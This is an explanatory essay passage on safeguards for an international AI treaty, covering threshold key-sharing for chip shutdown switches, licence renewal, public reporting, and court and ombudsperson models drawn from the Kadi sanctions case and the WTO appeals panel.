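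Cryptographers can divide a key so that no one person holds it. One method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line, any two holders can draw the line and find the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. More complicated curves allow other rules, such as requiring any three of five holders to recover the key.

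The choice of rule matters a great deal. In the table, each holder acts independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse the key and a 10 per cent chance of refusing to use it when a shutdown is necessary. Both percentages are invented.

| Who can shut down the chips | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that a necessary shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two | 19% | 1% |
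| Both of two together | 1% | 19% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Under the draft's rule for the Council, both powers must agree. With the mutual kill switches that Scher and colleagues mention in their notes, either power alone could permanently disable the other's chips. Requiring three of five key holders to agree does better than either arrangement in both columns, which is a good argument for giving keys to countries such as India, Brazil or Switzerland.

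The advantage depends on the holders being independent. Five close allies would tend to make the same mistake, and a great power could bribe or threaten smaller holders. The chips' manufacturer could also defeat the scheme by hiding a second way to switch them off, which is one reason China distrusts Nvidia's assurances.

Requiring chips to get regular permission to keep running would shift power again, because holders could stop the chips by doing nothing. If both powers had to renew every licence, either could shut down any data centre in the world by not renewing. Under the "any three of five" rule, three holders would have to withhold permission before anything stopped.

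### Public reports and courts

Public reports help outsiders notice abuse. A monitoring body could publish how many training runs each power refused, how many inspections found nothing and how often officials used emergency powers, without revealing how to build anything dangerous. If Chinese inspectors refused ten times as many Indian projects as Chinese ones, outsiders could see it. The MIRI draft requires a public statement after the use of force, but it does not require regular public statistics and keeps the details of tests on AI models secret by default. Reports also have limited effect on a government that does not mind criticism, as ElBaradei's experience shows.

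Courts can give an individual some protection. In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and countries around the world froze his money. He could not see the evidence or appeal to anyone independent at the UN. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European law that applied the sanctions to him, because it violated his right to a fair hearing and his property rights. The UN did not remove him from the list until 2012.

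The case helped persuade the Security Council to appoint an independent ombudsperson for that list in 2009. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off automatically after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or one of them sends the case to the full Council. An AI treaty could copy this for researchers and companies. A refused training run would go ahead if an independent reviewer found no good reason to stop it, unless both powers objected. People who fear extinction might think it reckless to let an unsafe run go ahead because one government stayed silent. The reviewer could instead handle only cases without that danger, such as lost jobs, seized chips and travel bans.

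A powerful country can also disable a court. The World Trade Organization's appeals panel heard disputes between governments, and every member had to agree on its judges. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A tribunal for an AI treaty would be just as vulnerable if the United States and China had to agree on its judges. The treaty could let sitting judges stay until replacements arrived, or let other members fill vacancies after a deadline, but both countries would have to accept that rule without knowing which cases they might lose.
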